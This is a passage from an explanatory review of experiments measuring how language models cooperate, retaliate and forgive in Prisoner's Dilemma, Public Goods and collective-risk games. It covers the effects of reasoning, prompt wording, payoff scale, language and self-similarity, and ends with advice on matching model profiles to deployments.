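| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, but only slightly for Claude. The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning, because extended thinking is a setting of a single model. GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so differences in training may also contribute to the gap between them.

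Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning alone by having GPT-4o write out a set number of steps before answering. Its contributions fell from 96 per cent to about 40 per cent with five or six steps, and to 33 per cent with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by more than half. So extra deliberation can make an ordinary model less cooperative. The reflection result is limited evidence, though, because contributions that start at 96 per cent have little room to rise. A fair test would also ask for reflection from a model that had first chosen to keep its points.

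Deliberation doesn't always have this effect. The four ordinary models in the game with sanctions also wrote out their reasons before choosing, and they kept contributing. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 memory experiments, Gemma 3 12B contributed to a three-player pool only when it reasoned first. Affonso found that extended reasoning made little difference to cooperation rates, but those rates combine Public Goods with other games, so they are only indirect counter-evidence. None of these 2026 studies reran the game with sanctions.

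Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's first response generous, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from games such as poker, but they don't test this. A simpler possibility is that reasoning models make different assumptions about what the prompt leaves out. Neither Li and Shirado nor Pal and colleagues told the models whose payoff mattered, and Li and Shirado's prompt left future interaction "uncertain". GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials under that wording. When Pal and colleagues told it that there would be no further interaction, it cooperated in none of 50 trials. If o1 assumed that the game would end after one round, that assumption would explain much of its apparent greed.

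### Do contributions decline as they do among people?

People usually start a repeated Public Goods game with fairly high contributions and then give less and less. Sanctions can reverse this. In the 2006 experiment, people moved to the group that could punish, and contributions there rose almost to the maximum. The decline in o1-mini's contributions looks like that of people who can't punish one another, although o1-mini mostly chose not to join the group with sanctions. The ordinary models ended up contributing about as much as people with sanctions do, but they didn't fine one another as often.

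Testing a model only in groups of its own copies may miss a decline in contributions that would appear in mixed groups, because the copies may never meet a free-rider. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds and, after each round, told them what the others had done. Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing almost all the time, while groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20 per cent of the time throughout.

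In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, contributions started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50. GPT-4o gave less as the game went on, and o1's increase didn't make up for it. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points, and four o1 agents gained 740. These figures appear to be the group's total gain compared with keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000.

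### What if the group must reach a target?

In a single round of an ordinary Public Goods game, a selfish player never gains by contributing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a collective-risk game, in which contributing can sometimes benefit a selfish player. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round a player can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. Players keep whatever they have left if the group's payments add up to the target of 120; otherwise, they lose it all with probability p.

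An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off only when p is above one half. But everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium for any p below 1, because no player can raise 120 units alone.

The study, released in October 2026, tested five models. The first three columns of results below come from groups made up of copies of the same model, at eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty. The last column shows how much the model contributed after the outcome could no longer change, in games with five scripted partners who all gave either nothing or the maximum.

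| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff (best possible: 25.5) | Wasted with partners who gave nothing, the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 | 0.1, 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 0.2, 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 | 12.1, 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 | 11.1, 16.2 |

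All the models except Grok contributed roughly 20 units at every risk above zero. People are more sensitive to the risk. In the original experiment with these rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk. Caution can't explain that, although a very cautious player might reasonably contribute 20 units against a small risk.

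In separate questions, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which plan earned more on average: contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet they kept contributing the same amount, so their behavior was not simply a result of misunderstanding the odds.

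The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Replacing this with neutral wording changed contributions little at zero risk, but adding a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered changed them a lot. The table gives average contributions out of 40.

| Model | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
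|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. The goal stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing pointlessly at zero risk, but it did not make them distinguish between levels of risk above zero.

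Even a version of Qwen3 without a thinking mode contributed almost three quarters less at zero risk when Huynh and colleagues gave it a selfish goal. If reasoning models tend to assume such a goal when the prompt gives none, that assumption could account for much of their free-riding. One could test this by giving the same model no goal, a selfish goal or a group goal, each with reasoning on and off. Huynh and colleagues did not try a group goal, so we can't tell from their result whether contributions fell because the model had a clear goal or because that goal was selfish.

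#### When others fall short

The models responded to their partners much more than to the risk. In games with partners who always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in every model's contributions except Grok's, and risk explained at most 5 per cent. For a player who always made the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation.

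The responses were still far from ideal. With partners who gave nothing, the group could never reach the target. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 8 units before stopping, a reasonable amount to give while finding out how the partners behaved. Qwen3 gave a total of 30, more than its usual share, including 12 after earlier rounds had made the target impossible to reach. Grok gave about as much as Qwen3. Claude and Gemini stopped almost completely once further contributions were useless.

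Qwen3 caused the most damage in the last round. In groups made up of its own copies, it usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then nothing, so its groups missed a target that another 2 units from each player would have met. This is a mistake even for a selfish player, although it looks like endgame defection. After nine such rounds, a player holds 22 units. If the others make their last contribution, giving 2 more secures the remaining 20, while giving nothing leaves an expected 22(1 − p), where p is the risk of losing everything if the group misses the target. Giving is better whenever p is above 9 per cent. Qwen3 skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't.

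One such player could make an otherwise reliable group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini contributed exactly its share, which left no margin, and it couldn't react to a shortfall in the final round because all players moved at the same time. Groups of Claude agents coped better because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary. A single Grok agent contributed so much more than its share that groups with five Qwen3 agents reached the target in most games. But GPT-5.6 Luna took advantage of this generosity, cutting its contribution to 10.5 units in groups with five Grok agents.

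Within a group, players who contribute less earn more, because all six face the same risk. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when agents copy those who earn more. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen3. At 90 per cent risk, the resulting groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups of six at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Qwen3 could outearn the other players in its group, but groups with more Qwen3 agents failed more often, which put Qwen3 at a disadvantage in the larger population.

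### Does the Prisoner's Dilemma predict play in groups?

People who cooperate in one game of this kind tend to cooperate in others, and so did Li and Shirado's eight models. The rank correlation between the models' cooperation rates in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods game is 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. But four models cooperated at least 93 per cent of the time in both games and the other four at most 23 per cent. The results therefore show that the Prisoner's Dilemma can separate cooperators from defectors, but give little evidence about the order within each group. The two games were also nearly the same task, since in both the model chose whether to give away 100 points or keep them.

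Models' behaviour in the two games matches less closely when the games are longer. DeepSeek V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, but contributed 72 per cent of its tokens in the repeated Public Goods game with sanctions. The repetition or the sanctions could explain this difference as much as the size of the group. Liu and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they tested the same model on repeated versions of both games. Gemma 3 12B almost always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it was shown any history, but contributed much less reliably in the three-player Public Goods game, so cooperation with one partner evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation in a group.

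Affonso's pooled cooperation rates don't show how the models rank in each game. But the published data record every game separately, so anyone could use them to rank the frontier models and the cheaper models as separate groups in each game.

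## How much does a profile change with the prompt and the partner?

Two prompts for the same game can produce opposite behaviour in one model. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's experiment but never did in Pal and colleagues'. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), it sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. The three prompts differed in wording and payoffs, but defecting earned more in all three. Other experiments allow the effects of individual factors to be compared because they varied one at a time: the stated goal, the size of the payoffs, the language and the model's information about its partner.

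### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues added one sentence to their single-round questions and asked each question 50 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated when the sentence was "Maximize your own number of points."

| Model | First round | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
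| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 16 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the sentence, all five models always continued mutual cooperation, and all except Gemini always cooperated in the first round. When the sentence was included, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always or almost always defected, while GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated with a partner who cooperated.

The sentence hardly changes the task, because the original prompt already told the models that their final reward was their total number of points. It also doesn't call for constant defection, because two copies that always defect earn 1 point a round, while two that cooperate earn 3. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o seem to have played a long game as if it had one round, perhaps partly because they had to answer with a single letter. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, Claude 3 Haiku had the same goal but wrote out its reasons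 first, and it nearly always cooperated.

GPT-5 and Llama both kept cooperating, but they would differ in how they recover from an accidental defection. By the recovery equations used earlier, two copies of GPT-5 would take about four rounds to recover with the sentence and about three without it. Llama's answers with the sentence match grim trigger, so two copies would never recover, whereas without it they would take about four rounds.

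Three more sentences encouraged competition. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost every time. "Try to get more points than the other agent" had the same effect on every model except Llama, which again played grim trigger. Constant defection suits that goal because a player that always defects never scores less than its partner. "Think about winning" had nearly the same effect as the instruction to maximize points, although GPT-5 became less willing to resume cooperation.

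Four more sentences encouraged altruism. With any of them, every model always cooperated in the first round, after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. Each model also cooperated in at least 41 of 50 trials after exploiting its partner. But the models differed in how often they forgave a betrayal (p_CD), as the table shows.

| Gist of the added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
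|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Collect points, but "do not exploit" | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| Score well while considering the partner's welfare | 0 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim for fairness | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Behave like a saint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The ranking of the models by forgiveness depends on which instruction the prompt includes. Gemini nearly always forgave when told to think about fair outcomes and hardly ever when told not to exploit, and Claude did the reverse. Claude and GPT-4o seem to have read "do not exploit" as ruling out retaliation too, so they cooperated unconditionally. They would earn nothing against a partner who always defects, although the same sentence included an instruction to accumulate many points.

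A kind instruction can slow a pair's recovery from an accidental defection. When GPT-5 had to think about fair outcomes, it nearly always retaliated once and always made amends after exploiting its partner, much like Forgiver. After a slip, two copies would take turns defecting for about 50 rounds on average. "Play like a pro", which mentions neither kindness nor competition, helped Claude recover faster. With that instruction, Claude cooperated after exploiting a partner in 5 trials instead of 50, and its other answers didn't change, so two copies would recover in about two rounds instead of alternating forever. But the same sentence made Llama play grim trigger. These calculations assume that a model responds only to the last round, which was not true of Claude when it saw two. Even so, the tone of an instruction is a poor guide to how a pair of agents will handle a mistake.

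### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the incentives, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way at any scale. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with five models, each playing copies of itself. They gave the models the traditional story of two suspects under interrogation and said the game would last ten rounds. The payoffs were penalties to minimize: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and 10 for a lone cooperator. The researchers multiplied these by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

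The table gives each model's average cooperation rate in per cent, followed by the gap in percentage points between its highest and lowest rates when one feature of the prompt changed. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The language column leaves out Chinese and Arabic because those prompts told the models to maximize a reward even though the payoffs were penalties.

| Model | Average cooperation | Gap across all ten scales | Gap across scales from 1 to 1,000 | Gap across English, French and Vietnamese |
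|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.5 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60.6 | 24.3 | 10.4 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.1 | 19.0 | 9.2 | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.3 | 63.6 | 25.6 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.5 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 10 |

For comparison, the most and least cooperative models differ by 34 points on average. Only Grok's cooperation rate changed by more than that when the payoffs changed. Grok cooperated 27 per cent of the time when the researchers multiplied the penalties by 0.01, the lowest rate of the five models, and 81 per cent of the time with the original penalties, the highest. For the other four models, much of the change came from penalties written as small decimals. With the original penalties or larger ones, Claude's and Qwen's rates varied so little that the differences could be chance.

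Grok's cooperation didn't consistently rise or fall as the stakes grew. In English, it cooperated in nearly every move when the researchers multiplied the penalties by 10 or by 1,000, but in only 72 per cent of moves when they multiplied them by 100. Grok may be responding to the particular numbers in the prompt, since neither caution nor boldness about high stakes would produce this pattern. Han and colleagues list several possible causes, including how models split numbers into pieces of text, but their experiment can't separate them.

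Claude's cooperation varied more with language than with payoff size. It cooperated in about 43 per cent of moves in French and 24 per cent in Vietnamese. Grok, however, cooperated most in Vietnamese, so a company that tests agents in English can't apply the same correction to every model for another language.

The researchers also divided up the variation between the 250 combinations of model, language and scale, and the model accounted for 45 per cent of it. Payoff scale and language accounted for 6 and 1.5 per cent through effects common to all models, and for another 18 and 17 per cent through effects that differed by model. These figures understate the prompt's importance, because each combination averages over agents with the cooperative and selfish descriptions. The next table shows how many points higher the cooperation rate was for "cooperative" agents than for "selfish" ones.

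| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous, because a "cooperative" suspect might stay loyal to the other suspect or might help the police, which means defecting. This explanation fits most of the results of Pal and colleagues, who told no story and found that altruistic instructions usually raised cooperation or left it unchanged. The main exception was Llama, which forgave fewer betrayals under all four altruistic instructions. The ambiguity doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed their response when the penalties became small.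 Han and colleagues also described every agent as either selfish or cooperative, so their experiment can't show how often these models cooperate by default.

### Does a model treat its own copies differently?

Many deployed agents will run on the same few models, so it matters whether a model cooperates more when it believes its partner is a copy of itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a Public Goods game. Two players each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds, and the game multiplied their contributions by 1.6. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. In half the games, the prompt described the partner as another AI agent. In the other half, it falsely gave the partner the model's own name.

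The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the models had to give reasons before each contribution, and the prompt repeated the rules and the partner's name every round. In the second, the prompt was worded differently and gave the name only once, and the models replied with just a number. The table shows how many more or fewer points each model contributed when told it was playing with itself, with the first version's figure listed first in each cell. Both players had the same instruction in these games.

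| Model | Prioritize the collective | No stated priority | Prioritize own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3, −0.5 | +0.5, +0.3 | +3.0, +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4, −0.3 | +0.5, +0.2 | +3.3, +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1, +0.4 | +0.2, −0.2 | +2.0, −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8, −0.1 | +0.1, −0.4 | +2.6, −0.6 |

In the first version, the name made models with a collective goal less generous and models with a selfish goal more generous. Long and Teplica suggest that models may have been responding to the idea of a partner with similar abilities. Without a stated goal, the name changed contributions by at most half a point.

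Long and Teplica's figures show that the effect was much weaker in the second version. Across all nine combinations of instructions and four models, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and its direction reversed in 14 of 36 cases. They nevertheless conclude that the effect carried over and was only slightly weaker. Part of the original effect probably came from repeating the name every round. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the repetitions and took them as emphasis on the "competitive framing".

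The models may not even have inferred from the name that they were playing themselves. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that its partner was "Claude Sonnet 4" but inferred only that it faced another AI. A useful control would be to give the partner a third model's name, to separate the effect of self-recognition from the effect of seeing any name.

In games among four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4 with a collective goal contributed up to almost 2.5 points more when it was given the name, whereas in pairs it had contributed slightly less. So naming a partner can change contributions, but so far nobody can predict in which direction.

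### Similar choices, or the same model?

A player might have reason to treat a copy of itself differently even without any loyalty to it. If the two are certain to make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating. This is a reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory, which counts a player's own choice as evidence about the other's, but not under causal decision theory, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

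Kundu and colleagues gave nine models similarity scores between 0 and 100 per cent in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and asked for ten decisions at each score. With no score in the prompt, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in seven of ten decisions, and returned to defecting at higher scores.

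The switch between 60 and 80 per cent is about where a calculation would put it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator 0, which fits the results that Kundu and colleagues report. Let s be the chance that the partner makes the same choice. If a dissimilar partner simply defects, cooperating earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 1/2. If a dissimilar partner does the opposite of whatever the model does, defecting earns s + 3(1 − s), and cooperation is better only when

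2s > 3 − 2s, that is, when s > 3/4.

In their written reasoning, the models made both assumptions, but the first was more common. They also mentioned their own payoff far more often than the total for both players. This suggests that most of the cooperation was self-interested and would disappear if the model stopped believing the score.

Current models are too easily influenced by the score. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma, of the five models tested, mostly ignored it. Even so, when this meaningless score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated in about 25 per cent of decisions and Gemma in about 67 per cent. Claude's odd drop in cooperation at high scores disappeared once the prompt named a source for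 the score, so the drop may not be a lasting trait.

Models also overestimate their similarity when they judge it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers agreed so rarely that scores based on agreement led to almost no cooperation, and pairs earned only 2 per cent of the possible gain over mutual defection. When the models estimated similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores and earned 62 per cent of the gain. Both players benefited from the inflated scores as long as both believed them. But GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score, so a partner that trusts a high score when playing against it will lose.

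Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested the effects of similar choices and shared identity separately, in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. This may explain why the names used by Long and Teplica had erratic effects, since a name identifies the partner but does not directly indicate whether the partner will choose the same move.

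Za and colleagues also found that model families respond in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. This is understandable, because causal and evidential decision theory give opposite advice to a player whose partner will probably make the same choice, and each has defenders who call it the rational theory. The models in Pal and colleagues' study split in a similar way when told to "Maximize your own number of points." An instruction to be rational therefore doesn't specify a strategy, and two agents given the same instruction may each act differently from what the other expects.

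### What stays the same?

Some features stayed the same under almost every change. Four of the models tested by Pal and colleagues (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5) never cooperated right after a betrayal in 19 conditions, which gave 950 trials for each model. These conditions were the original questions, each competitive sentence, "Play like a pro", all four stopping probabilities, and every cost of cooperation from 1 to 9 points. All four models did forgive some betrayals when the prompt included an altruistic sentence. Gemini and GPT-5 also forgave a few when cooperating cost nothing, and GPT-5 usually forgave a partner it had exploited one round earlier.

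Llama's forgiveness was unstable. As the number of points given up by cooperating rose from 1 to 5, it forgave 43, 13, 30, 17 and 5 betrayals out of 50, and at 8 points it forgave 22. Most of the models varied in how they behaved after a retaliation, and whether cooperation recovers depends on that behaviour. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that any of the other four models will punish a betrayal under an ordinary prompt, but much less confident about when it will stop punishing.

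The ranking of models by cooperation rate can also stay the same when payoffs change, within limits. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the order was Grok, Gemini, GPT, Claude, Qwen at four successive payoff scales, from the original penalties to penalties ten times as large, but it changed when the penalties became very small or very large. Rankings carry over much less reliably from one game to another. Grok 4.20 contributed almost everything it had in the collective-risk games of Huynh and colleagues but defected essentially every time in the single-round game of Kundu and colleagues, although the two studies may have used different reasoning settings.

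Za and colleagues used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict its behaviour in scenarios they had held back. On average, the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour (R² = 0.51).

Explaining 51 per cent of the variance cuts the typical error by only 30 per cent, because the error shrinks with the square root of the unexplained share, and the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, guessing the average would typically miss by 30 points and the calibrated prediction by 21. A 21-point error would be small enough to help in choosing between a model that cooperates 20 per cent of the time and one that cooperates 80 per cent, but not between models at 50 and 60 per cent.

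Some of the unexplained half may be sampling noise that no method could predict. A rate of 50 per cent measured from ten independent decisions has a standard error of 16 points. The rest would come from real differences in how a model responds to particular scenarios. The R² is an average, so the method may still predict some models badly. Held-out scenarios usually resemble the calibration scenarios from the same study, so predictions for a real negotiation or purchase would probably be worse.

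### Are the models remembering famous games?

A profile might also look stable because the model has learned the standard answer. Many textbooks present the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs and recommend tit-for-tat. A model that recognizes the game could repeat that advice without working out the incentives, then behave differently in a contract dispute that has the same incentives but doesn't resemble the textbook game.

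Several results are consistent with some reliance on familiar material. Three of the models Pal and colleagues tested still cooperated in the first round after a change in payoffs removed any benefit from doing so. They also asked the models about two past rounds, partly because theorists have published much less about strategies with longer memories. All five models' profiles were equilibria in an endless game when based on one past round, but only those of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were when based on two. Memorization would produce weaker performance on less familiar material, but the two-round questions were also harder because the models had to answer consistently across sixteen different histories.

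Memory can't be the whole explanation. In Han and colleagues' experiment, every prompt told the same famous story, and only the numbers or the language changed. A model that only recalled the right move for the Prisoner's Dilemma would have played the same way throughout. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested also played the harmony game differently from the real dilemma, as the harmony game's payoffs require.

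Disguising the game is an incomplete test, because new wording can change the model's goals as well as its ability to recognize the game. A better test would use two versions of the game, one with the same incentives in an unfamiliar setting and one with the familiar story but payoffs changed so that the textbook answer is wrong. A model that works from the incentives should keep its strategy in the first version and change it in the second.

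### Does a human-like average mean human-like play?

Researchers who use language models to simulate people often check whether the model's cooperation rate matches that of a human group. This check is too weak, because models with similar rates can play very differently. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B cooperated at average rates of 41.5 and 43.5 per cent. But Claude cooperated in either all ten rounds or none in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for Qwen. If Qwen had chosen each move independently with the same average cooperation rate, its figure would have been about 0.4 per cent.

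The descriptions in the prompt account for much of the difference. Qwen cooperated in 7 per cent of moves when the prompt called it cooperative and in 80 per cent when it called it selfish. Its average, 43.5 per cent, is far from both. A human group that cooperated about 43 per cent of the time would match that average even though it played very differently from Qwen.

The difference affects what a simulation would predict, because a policy of excluding defectors can work in one group and fail in another with the same 50 per cent cooperation rate. Suppose that half of a group always cooperates and half always defects. With the standard payoffs and random partners, the defectors average 3 points a round and the cooperators 1.5, and removing the defectors raises the cooperators' average to 3. If instead every player cooperates at random half of the time, everyone averages 2.25 and there are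 no persistent defectors to remove.

A model that stands in for individual people would need to roughly match the spread of their cooperation rates, their responses to a partner's last move and their changes over time, as well as their mean cooperation rate. The models tested by Gao and Raffo fail a simpler requirement. People cooperate much more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, but none of these models did.

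## Which profile suits which deployment?

People who choose a model for repeated dealings usually need either cooperation that survives accidents or commitments that strangers will believe. A forgiving model suits the first need, because it keeps a lost message or a bug from starting a spiral of defection. The second need is harder to match to a profile, because a commitment can be a threat or a promise.

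A threat is credible if the partner can be sure of retaliation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requires a low p_CD, and also a low p_DD if the partner might keep defecting. A promise to cooperate is credible if the player cooperates even when defecting is safe, such as in a known last round or with a partner who never retaliates.

Selfish players find threats easier to keep than promises. Defecting always earns more in the round itself, so retaliating requires no immediate sacrifice, although it may reduce later cooperation. A player who keeps a promise to a cooperative partner earns 3 points instead of 5, and in the last round has no chance to make up the loss later.

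A player can make both credible threats and credible promises. A tit-for-tat player that keeps to its rule in the last round punishes every defection and never cheats a partner who has just cooperated. But instructions that make a model's promises more credible can also stop its threats from being credible. When Pal and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 not to exploit others, it stopped retaliating as well.

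### What forgiveness costs over ten rounds

The table shows how the standard strategies score over ten rounds with the usual payoffs. Two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, or 60 as a pair. In the last column, two copies of the same strategy play each other, and one of them defects by mistake in the first round.

| Strategy | Constant defector earns | Strategy earns against it | Two copies earn jointly after a slip |
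|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 5 | 55 |
| Forgiver | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 26 | 6 | 57 |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 50 |
| Grim trigger | 14 | 9 | 23 |

Grim trigger does no better than tit-for-tat against a constant defector, which scores 14 points against either. But after a single slip, two grim trigger players lose 37 points, while two tit-for-tat players lose only 10. Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver recover better than grim trigger, but a constant defector earns as much against them as a cooperator would, so they don't deter constant defection.

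Generous tit-for-tat comes closest to meeting both needs. Its q can be as high as 1/3 without inviting occasional defections. A partner who defects once and then cooperates expects 5 + 3q points over the two rounds, compared with 6 for cooperating in both, so defecting scores more only when q is above 1/3.

Whether this generosity pays depends on how common accidents and exploiters are. Suppose a share e of an agent's partners always defect and the rest are copies of itself, and a share s of the matches between copies contain a slip in round one. Compared with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat loses 3 points in each match with a defector and gains about 3.5 points per player in each match with a slip. It earns more overall when

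3.5s(1 − e) > 3e.

If one match in ten contains a slip, a generous agent does better than tit-for-tat as long as no more than about one partner in ten always defects. If one match in a hundred contains a slip, the limit is about one partner in a hundred. A generous agent therefore suits settings where, roughly, matches with slips are at least as common as exploiters. The limit is lower if slips come late in the match, when tit-for-tat has fewer rounds left in which to lose points. Exploiters who can recognize a generous agent may also seek it out, which would raise the share of exploiters it meets.

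### Agents that belong to one firm

Suppose a firm runs twenty agents that all call the same outside service, which accepts a limited number of requests per minute. An agent that retries immediately after a refusal gets more of its own work done, but if every agent does this, the service blocks them all. A network fault can also make a well-behaved agent look greedy.

The firm receives both players' payoffs, so only the joint score matters. Retaliation is then mostly waste, even against an agent that is permanently faulty. A constant defector and a constant cooperator earn 50 points between them, while a constant defector and a tit-for-tat player earn 23. The firm can repair or switch off the faulty agent, which no player in the game can do. (If overuse makes the service collapse, tolerating a greedy agent costs more than these payoffs suggest.)

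The firm should therefore look for a model that rarely defects first and quickly returns to cooperation. Of the profiles measured so far, GPT-5's fits reasonably well, because two copies should recover quickly from an accidental defection. Llama 3.3 70B should recover almost as fast, but its behaviour varied too much between prompts and studies to rely on. Claude 3 Haiku also looks suitable, but it dates from 2024 and the newer Haiku 4.5 forgives far less. These recovery times are calculated, not observed, so the firm should test a model before buying it.

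The firm may not need a cooperative model if it gives each agent a quota or has a scheduler decide which agent sends the next request. An agent then gains little by requesting more than its share, so its profile hardly matters.

### A buyer's agent among unknown sellers

An agent might order supplies every week from sellers whose agents run on unknown models. A seller can deliver worse goods than it promised, so the buyer's agent needs a credible threat to take its orders elsewhere. Sellers who deliver before payment also need to believe the buyer's agent's promise to pay.

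Tit-for-tat suits this case better than Forgiver, because some sellers may keep defecting as long as they profit from it. Claude Opus 4.6 is the closest match among the measured models. It usually returned cooperation, rarely forgave a defection and often kept cooperating in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro retaliated about as reliably but never cooperated in the last round, so a seller who knew this would want payment before the final delivery. GPT-5 has the same weakness.

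The case for Opus 4.6 is weak because its figures come from a mix of games played against programs. The buyer would also have to tell the agent to look after their money, and a similar instruction made the older Claude Sonnet 4 defect every time.

A threat also deters only sellers who know about it. New sellers can't observe p_CD, so the agent must either state its policy or have a public record of following it. Stating a policy helps only if sellers have reason to believe what such agents say.

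### Do models do what they announce?

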